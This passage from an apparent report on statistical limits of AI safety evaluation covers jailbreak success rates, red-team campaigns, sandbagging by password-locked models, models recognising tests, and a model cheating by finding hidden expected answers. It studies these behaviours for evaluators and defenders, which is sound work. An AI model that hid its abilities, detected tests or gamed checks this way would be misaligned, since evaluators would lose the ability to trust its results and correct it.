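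Schaeffer and colleagues used the probability that a model assigns to a benchmark's reference solutions to predict how often it would solve the problems. The relationship was stable even when they fitted it only to models with up to 100,000 times less training compute than the target model. But its predictions were about as accurate as those based on training compute, and slightly worse when the model had many attempts at each problem, which is when rare successes matter most. Schaeffer and colleagues studied only one family of models, on mathematics problems.

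### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses output probabilities to forecast what a model will do over many more queries than the evaluator has tested. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour of concern. Two queries that have not yet produced the behaviour might have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, but a pass-or-fail record would not show the difference. In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

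To forecast these, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line at the top end:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, and call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the extreme value distribution it assumes. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for ψ gives the score to expect from the most dangerous of *n* queries:

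ψₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*.

Since *a* is negative, the score rises with *n*, and −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If this continues, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000, so the most dangerous of 100,000 queries would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts.

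Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used evaluations of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

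They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so its forecasts depend mainly on typical queries. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
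| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one target answer in the deployment, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The simulated deployments in the last row contained up to 500,000 queries. The chance of at least one target answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one, because many small probabilities add up.

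The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which suggests that some misses were very large. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent accuracy figure, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

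Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 responses to each query and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The 1/*n* limit applies again here, because a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually score zero. When fewer than ten queries for a substance had nonzero scores, they sampled 500 responses to each. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent.

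In another experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that adapt a model to a job. They forecast whether any of these prompts would lead the model to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating answers to multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the evaluation had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50 percent, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

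The forecast assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, as they would if users found new applications or attackers adapted their queries to the model. The fit uses only ten points, and the method gives no margin of error. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluations, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have been too expensive.

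The straight-line extrapolation can fail even when evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an unusual trick that always works. An evaluation of 1,000 queries would have a 98 percent chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would not reflect the trick. A deployment of 90,000 queries would have an 83 percent chance of containing at least one. Dorman and colleagues propose combining this kind of extrapolation with their precise estimates for a few prompts, but better estimates for the tested prompts would not reveal the trick either.

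### Which methods can support a claim of absence

The milestone method gives a valid upper bound if the agent has to pass every milestone and the prepared starting points are at least as favourable as those it would reach on its own, including after earlier failures. If several routes lead to the goal, the evaluator can bound each one and add the bounds, provided the list of routes is complete.

A more cautious version tests only one unavoidable milestone. The agent cannot complete the whole task more often than it passes that milestone after reaching it, so 299 straight failures from a suitable starting point put the success rate for the whole task below 1 percent. This version loses the large gain from multiplying the success rates of several stages, but the evaluator no longer has to assume that every other stage was measured correctly.

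Output probabilities can be used to rule out a behaviour if the evaluator can list every output that would count as that behaviour. Importance sampling can support an upper bound if the sampler reaches every important way the model could succeed. This is plausible for a readability score but hard to show for a cyberattack. Where these conditions fail, both methods can still show that a behaviour is possible and roughly how likely its known forms are.

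Tail extrapolation is currently better suited to ranking risks than to bounding them. Jones and colleagues used it to choose which of two models should write attack queries under a fixed budget. It made the better choice 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79 percent of the time. A developer could use such forecasts to decide which behaviours to investigate first. They cannot replace an upper bound that is too low at most 5 percent of the time, because they are too low a third of the time.

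An evaluator could try to turn the forecasts into upper bounds by multiplying each one by a safety factor, such as 1,000, and checking the bounds on deployments small enough to measure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of such bounds are too low would take 59 independent checks, with the true value below the bound in every one. That would justify the safety factor for deployments of the size tested. Using it for a billion queries would require assuming that the tail keeps the same shape far beyond the tested range, which the checks could not show.

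## When the tested system or an attacker works against the test

Tail forecasts, like most of the methods described so far, assume that later queries resemble the tested ones. An attacker can break that assumption by searching for the inputs that work best. The tested system can also distort the result by hiding what it can do or by cheating on the tasks. Running more trials does little to solve these problems.

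### Average and worst-case success rates

An evaluator who tests randomly chosen prompts estimates an average success rate. An attacker needs only the best prompt, so security depends on the highest success rate of any prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do. A test of 299 random prompts has a 97 percent chance of missing it. The evaluator can correctly report an average rate below 1 percent, but an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed every time.

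The average is also of little use for predicting what happens when an attacker keeps trying. The table compares three invented models with the same average success rate of 1 percent.

| How success is spread over prompts | One attempt at a random prompt | Prompts that work at least once in 392 attempts | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 10% on a tenth of prompts | 1% | 10% | 10% |
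| 100% on one prompt in 100 | 1% | 1% | 100% |

The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison of two ways to bypass a model's safety training, with success rates of 89 and 31 percent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the apparently better method had 392 responses per prompt to choose from, while the other had one. In the paper's own experiments on two Llama 2 models, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20 percent under most sampling settings. The share of prompts that worked at least once in 49 attempts varied much more, because some settings gave a small chance of success to many prompts that had almost none under other settings.

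Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a test can be when behaviour depends on a condition that is rare in testing and common in use. One example is a self-driving car that its developer tests mostly in dry weather and a customer drives in a snowy region. Suppose the condition occurs in a fraction ε of test inputs and δ of real ones, and the evaluator samples *m* test inputs at random. For any method of estimating the real-world risk, there is some model for which the average error is at least

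(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*,

where *L* is the difference in expected loss between inputs with and without the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 test inputs, a condition found in one test input in 10,000 but half of real ones, and *L* at 1, the error is at least 11 percentage points.

The limit is much weaker for an evaluator who chooses each input based on earlier answers. In the same example, Srivastava's bound guarantees an error of only about 0.002 percentage points. Srivastava gets a severe limit on adaptive testing only by assuming a cryptographically protected trigger that no evaluator without the key could feasibly find. The result is therefore a strong argument against relying on random sampling but a much weaker one against skilled searching.

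Public benchmarks may also be unlike real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the queries. This does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

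### Campaigns as trials

Evaluators can search for the worst case by hiring experts who adapt their attacks to the model's replies. Such a campaign counts as a single trial. Kaur counts a second campaign as an independent trial only if the evaluator starts again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is

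1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45 percent.

Suppose an evaluator runs five campaigns of 100 prompts each and none succeeds. Counting the prompts as 500 independent trials gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.6 percent on the success rate per prompt. Counting the campaigns as five trials gives an upper bound of 45 percent per campaign. A rate that high would be dangerous, because if ten attackers each ran one independent campaign, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99 percent.

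Ruling out a 10 percent chance of success per campaign takes 29 failed campaigns, and ruling out 5 percent takes 59. Few evaluators could run that many if each campaign took experts several weeks. Experts with similar training may also overlook the same weaknesses, and this correlation between campaigns can make even a bound of 45 percent too low. The bound also applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

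### The sandbagging floor

Suppose a capable model hides its ability throughout a test with probability *s*. Otherwise, it succeeds on each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance that *n* trials produce no successes is

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

More trials shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The table uses a 1 percent success rate and a 50 percent prior probability that the model has the capability.

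| Failed trials | Chance of missing the capability, *s* = 0 | Chance of missing it, *s* = 0.2 | Probability that it is present after the test, *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 68.4% | 40.6% |
| 299 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 19.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

A model without the capability always fails, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result equals the chance of missing the capability in a model that has it. That chance is at least *s*, so a clean result favours absence by at most 1/*s* to 1. If *s* is 0.2, the limit is 5 to 1, and an evaluator who started from even odds cannot put the probability of the capability below 16.7 percent.

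Therefore, no number of trials can keep the chance of false assurance at 5 percent unless *s* is below 5 percent. The required number of trials rises from the usual 299 to 347 if *s* is 2 percent and to 455 if it is 4 percent.

The floor exists because the model hides its ability in every trial or in none, which is an extreme form of correlation. If it instead hid its ability in a random 20 percent of trials, its success rate would fall from 1 to 0.8 percent, and 373 trials without a success would rule out a true rate of 1 percent. Using more varied tasks does not remove the floor if one decision governs the model's behaviour on all of them. Kaur makes this point with a theorem from information theory, which implies that results passing through a single strategic choice cannot carry more information than the choice itself. Ten benchmarks with no successes would still favour the ability being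 absent by at most 5 to 1.

A check that works differently can lower the floor on the chance of false assurance. If it exposes 90 percent of models that hide their ability, the floor falls from 20 to 2 percent. The evaluator would then need 327 trials without a success to keep the total chance at 5 percent.

None of this gives the value of *s* for a real model. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that sandbagging is unlikely: the model cannot work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. A model that hides only a few abilities may have conspicuous gaps, while training is more likely to remove the habit from a model that hides many. These checks are less useful when nobody knows how well the model should perform, as with a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked.

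Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no test of a system's outputs can detect an exact imitation of a weaker system. A developer who argues from outputs alone that a system lacks an ability must therefore assume that the system is not hiding it. The proof does not show that any real model can imitate another exactly, and an imperfect imitation might still be detectable. Mahran also treats a fine-tuned model as a different system, so the proof does not rule out using training to recover a hidden ability.

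### Positive controls and the two rates

To interpret a null result, an evaluator has to know how often the procedure succeeds on capable systems and how often it appears to succeed on incapable ones. Call these rates *q*1 and *q*0. If the procedure consists of *n* independent campaigns, all of them fail with probability (1 − *q*1)^*n* when the system is capable and (1 − *q*0)^*n* when it is not. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

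[(1 − *q*1)/(1 − *q*0)]^*n*.

In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time if the system has the capability and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't, so one failure cuts the odds of the capability by a factor of nine. If scoring errors or cheating raised the second rate, *q*0, to 85 percent, five failures would cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

The evaluator can estimate *q*1 with a positive control and *q*0 with a negative control, a system known to lack the capability. These estimates also need enough runs. If the procedure succeeds in all ten runs on the positive control, the 95 percent lower bound on *q*1 is 74 percent. If it fails in all ten runs on the negative control, the 95 percent upper bound on *q*0 is 26 percent. At those bounds, one failed campaign against the target cuts the odds that it has the capability by a factor of only 2.9.

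A control that performs as well as it can may also be a poor stand-in for a system that sandbags. Kaur warns that *q*1 will then overstate how well the procedure works on the target. Suppose a capable target hides its ability with probability *s*, and while hiding it produces false successes as often as an incapable system. The likelihood ratio becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*)[(1 − *q*1)/(1 − *q*0)]^*n*.

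With *s* at 0.2 and the original rates of 90 and 10 percent, one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of 3.5 instead of 9. Five failed campaigns cut them by a factor of 5 instead of about 59,000.

Evaluators could use a control that sandbags. Redwood Research describes a general approach of replacing an untrusted model with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous as the model it represents. A sandbagging control would have to be at least as hard to expose as the target. That is difficult to show, because the evaluator doesn't know whether or how the target would hide its ability.

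### An attempt to catch sandbagging models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could identify which of five models had been built to sandbag. A red team had trained two of them to perform like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion.

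The password let the researchers verify that the ability was there. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. A blue team of three or four people, who did not know which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to investigate. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

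The blue team classified a model correctly if they assigned at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging to a sandbagging model, or at most 50 percent to a benign one.

| Model | Actual type | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
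| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, Cedar was the only model they were confident a developer should deploy. The scoring rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate their probabilities, but choosing Cedar was a clear case of false assurance. The probes had indicated deception in Cedar, but they had also given false alarms on other models, and the team did not trust the probes.

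Training was the most successful method. The blue team fine-tuned models on one correct solution to a task, then measured how much their performance on similar tasks improved. Training fully restored Cedar's hidden ability. The team ran out of time to try it on Yew or on the task where Oak sandbagged. Later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on that task by about 35 percentage points. Training also raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by 10 points, even though Baobab was benign.

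That false alarm matters to an evaluator checking whether a model is sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to measure the model's capability can use the higher score, whatever caused the improvement. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even though they cannot reliably detect it.

The method requires a correct solution to a task like the one being tested. Redwood Research notes that people may be unable to demonstrate tasks on which models outperform them. Training on other tasks is a weaker substitute, and Taylor and colleagues found that it did not help against selective sandbagging. In Redwood's example, ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, and it is in the test half, the training may never affect the sandbagging.

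The contest is also too small to estimate a detection rate. Training restored the ability of both sandbagging models, but two successes out of two give a 95 percent lower bound of only 22 percent. On that evidence alone, an evaluator who started with a sandbagging floor of 20 percent could claim to have reduced it only to 15.5 percent. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. But the password-locked models may also be harder to catch, because the red team trained them to underperform directly and they did not need to reason about it in writing.

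Later work has not produced a dependable detector. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probe performance varies between models and that probes perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a statistical test from psychologists who assess whether patients are faking memory problems. Someone who guesses on 100 true-or-false questions has a 4.4 percent chance of getting 41 or fewer right. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small language models instructed to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines this bias as another possible sign of sandbagging,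 but acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern of answers. The below-chance test cannot work on tasks such as finding a software vulnerability, because a guess almost never succeeds and no score can be significantly below chance.

### Whether models recognise tests

A model that sandbags only during evaluations has to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark, and combined the answers into a score.

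Each model's result is an AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. If the scores for evaluations and real conversations followed normal distributions with equal spread, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 could identify about 54 percent of evaluations while mistaking 5 percent of real conversations for tests.

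These figures are sensitive to the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. Differences in which model had written the real-use transcripts explained 11 percent of the variation in scores for those transcripts. The transcripts came from public sources and may not match any developer's actual traffic. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, so a model could sandbag on this test too.

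Asking a model whether it is in a test measures whether it can recognise one, which is different from whether it notices unprompted. According to Li and colleagues' review of earlier work, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluation rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These rates are lower bounds on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

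Models that recognise an evaluation also don't necessarily sandbag. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. If a capable model recognises 90 percent of evaluations but hides its ability in only 5 percent of those, *s* is 4.5 percent. The AUROC helps estimate how often the model recognises an evaluation, but not how often it then hides its ability.

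Researchers have tried to measure the second by changing a model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues, whose work the same paper describes, trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often lack the access this requires. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model referred to being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

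### Cheating and apparent successes

Cheating creates the opposite problem to sandbagging, because a model that cheats can pass a task without having the ability the task was meant to measure. METR (2026) found cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

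METR tried to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
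| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The first row follows METR's usual method, which would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raises the estimate at least 24-fold, while the confidence interval under the usual method spans only a factor of eight. That interval covers sampling error but not the choice of scoring rule. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

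Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, and counting it as a success assumes that the model would have passed. Discarding cheating attempts assumes that the remaining ones are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats more on hard tasks. In METR's case, discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

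The choice of how to count cheating also affects a claim that a capability is rare. Suppose a model makes 299 attempts, cheats in 20 and fails the other 279 without cheating. Counting the cheating as failure gives an upper bound of 1.0 percent on the success rate, and discarding it gives 1.07 percent. If the model could have completed all 20 tasks without cheating, the bound would be about 9.6 percent. Repairing the tasks and running them again is better than choosing between these figures.

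Undetected cheating is a form of scoring error. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the observed success rate when the scorer is imperfect:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the TPR is 90 percent and the FPR is 1 percent, the observed rate is about 1.1 percent and 92 percent of apparent successes are false. Missed successes matter more when the scorer accepts nothing. With a TPR of 50 percent, 299 rejected attempts rule out a true rate of 2 percent but not 1 percent.

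Chouldechova and colleagues also show that a scorer can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look worse. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50 percent and the scorer is right 80 percent of the time on each, but the observed rates are 46 and 60 percent. A positive control therefore has to test the scorer on the kind of output the target produces.

METR was somewhat reassured by how visible the cheating was, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch overt misbehaviour, it would probably catch more worrying tendencies too. This reasoning treats the cheating as an informal positive control for the monitoring. The cheating shows that the monitoring can detect behaviour that a model makes little effort to hide, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitoring can detect behaviour that a model conceals well. METR says that it could become more concerned if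 future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

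## What published null results establish

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology found no significant effect. From June to August 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to work with harmless materials on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

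The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed all three. The trial turned out to be much less able to detect AI uplift than the researchers had planned, which limits how strongly this result counts against it.

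### Planned and actual success rates

To choose a sample size, the researchers assumed a success rate for each task. The table compares these assumed rates with the results. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 12 in the group without language models and 13 in the group with them. The results still count these people in their assigned groups.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with language models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with language models |
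|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, multiplying the planned rates would give completion rates of 13.0 percent without language models and 31.2 percent with them. The researchers expected people who were good at cell culture to be better at virus production too, so they assumed a correlation of 0.40 between those tasks. For two tasks with success rates *a* and *b* and a correlation of ρ, the chance of succeeding at both is

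*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

For the internet group this gives 32.1 percent, and multiplying by the 58.5 percent for cloning gives 18.8 percent, as in the plan. For the other group the same calculation gives 39.4 percent, below the published 40.4 percent. The difference has little effect on the required sample size. With a one-sided alpha of 5 percent and 90 percent power, the normal-approximation formula requires 73 people per group for the published rates and 79 for the recalculated ones. The researchers calculated that they needed about 75 per group, and aimed to enrol 160 people in total to allow for dropout.

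The larger error was in the success rates. Cell culture went roughly as planned for the internet group, but fewer than a fifth of participants in either group succeeded at cloning. The researchers had expected about 44 people to complete all three tasks, but only nine did. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed for a companion study were also too optimistic. They predicted completion rates of 12 and 27 percent, which would still have given the trial about 77 percent power.

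The correlation between tasks was also stronger than planned. If success at each task had been independent, the actual task rates would have given completion rates of 1.2 percent without language models and 2.0 percent with them. More people finished because the same participants tended to succeed at the hard tasks. Without this correlation, the trial would probably have ended with two or three completions and even less evidence about uplift.

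### What nine successes can rule out

The researchers had registered a test based on the normal approximation, but switched to Fisher's exact test because so few people succeeded. They switched before they knew which group each participant was in, so they could not have chosen the test to favour a particular result. The switch did not affect the conclusion, since Fisher's test gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.759 and the original test would have given about 0.64.

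The observed risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The observed risk difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

The data therefore exclude the absolute effect in the plan, because an increase of 21.6 points is far above the upper limit of 6.9. But they do not exclude the relative effect, which the plan assumed would be slightly more than a doubling of the completion rate. Only 6.6 percent of the internet group finished, so a doubling would add 6.6 points, which is still inside the interval.

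The researchers later used the internet group's actual completion rate to calculate that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent to detect an odds ratio of 3. They chose these effect sizes without reference to the observed effect, which avoids the circularity of "observed power". The normal formula gives similar figures, 34 and 67 percent. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used for the main result, would have detected the two effects only about 24 and 58 percent of the time.

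The table gives the likelihood ratio between no effect and each of several true risk ratios, using the base rate that best fits the data in each case.

| True risk ratio | How many times as probable the observed counts are if there is no effect | Probability of this effect after the trial, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 1.4 | 42% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 12% |

The trial is fairly good evidence against a tripling, weak evidence against a doubling and almost no evidence against a smaller benefit. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent with 80 percent power would take about 251 people per group, more than three times as many as took part.

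A test of whether uplift was below a margin of 5 percentage points would also have been inconclusive, because the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the risk difference is about 5.4 points. The trial would have passed with a margin of 6 points, but the researchers had not set a margin, and choosing 6 points after seeing the data would be fitting the standard to the result.

Dropout does not explain the null result. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (64 in each group), the risk ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.64.

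### Evidence from the other tasks and from partial progress

After seeing the results, the researchers tried to compensate for the small number of completions by fitting a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five of the trial's tasks, which also included a pipetting test and a measurement of RNA. The model estimates that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability of a positive effect is 85.5 percent. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

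This analysis uses more data than the main comparison, and three other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But it has weaknesses as evidence about rare successes. About 78 percent of successes came from pipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks. In the internet group, 78 percent of people passed the pipetting test, so the risk ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.29. The hierarchical model pulls estimates for difficult tasks towards those for easy ones, which is reasonable only if language models help with both in similar ways.

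Language models may well help more with some tasks than others. They gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for cloning. Participants with language models requested the correct cloning materials at about the same rate as those without.

The upper limit of 2.62 also applies to one typical task. If language models multiplied the success rate at each of three independent tasks by 1.42, they would multiply the rate of completing all three by about 2.9. A modest effect on each task can therefore produce a large effect on the sequence, although correlation between the tasks reduces the difference between the two effects.

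The models look better when partial progress is counted. The researchers defined a milestone for each task in advance, such as keeping cells alive through one round of growth instead of three.

| Task | Reached milestone, internet only | Reached milestone, with language models | One-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 0.099 |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 0.307 |
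| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 0.607 |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% | 18.2% | 0.084 |

A finer breakdown divided the four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of people with language models than without reached the step. The exception was completing cloning. The steps are far from independent, because the same people attempted all the tasks and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A result this one-sided is therefore more likely to occur by chance than it would be with independent steps, where it would happen about five times in a million. The study's model of progress through the steps, fitted separately to each task, gives probabilities of a positive effect between 81 and 96 percent.

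The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture. People with language models succeeded about six days earlier on average (*p* = 0.02), and more of them succeeded at all (*p* = 0.059). Among participants who attended enough sessions, the difference in success rates was significant (*p* = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks because they argued that each task measures a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks would have required a *p*-value below 0.0125. The uncorrected result deserves attention when missing a real effect is the greater worry, but it is weaker evidence than a significant main outcome would have been.

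This evidence makes a small benefit more plausible than no effect, especially early in a task, but it does not show that more people would finish. Someone who gets started faster may still fail at cloning, where most participants failed with or without AI.

The result is also specific to the people and models in the trial. Most participants were undergraduates, and they had four hours of training in using language models. Their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the study, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture. The models available at the start included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The researchers warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could enable.

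### Better answers without better laboratory work

The newer *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect on a different outcome, accuracy on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts with only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert results.

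This study measured the accuracy of answers, while the laboratory trial measured whether people completed physical work, so their ratios are not comparable and the results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that lack of knowledge was not the only thing holding novices back in the laboratory. An evaluator could overestimate what novices can do in practice by testing only their knowledge, or miss a large improvement in their knowledge by testing only laboratory completion.

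Zhang and colleagues also found that language models working alone often did better than the novices using them. An uplift trial measures what people get out of a model, so a null result can reflect users' limitations. If people become better at using models, or developers make them easier to use, uplift could rise without any increase in the models' knowledge.

### Two studies from 2024 and a disputed correction

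Earlier uplift studies were smaller and measured written plans or answers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a study by the research organisation RAND in which teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9, and overall scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without a model.

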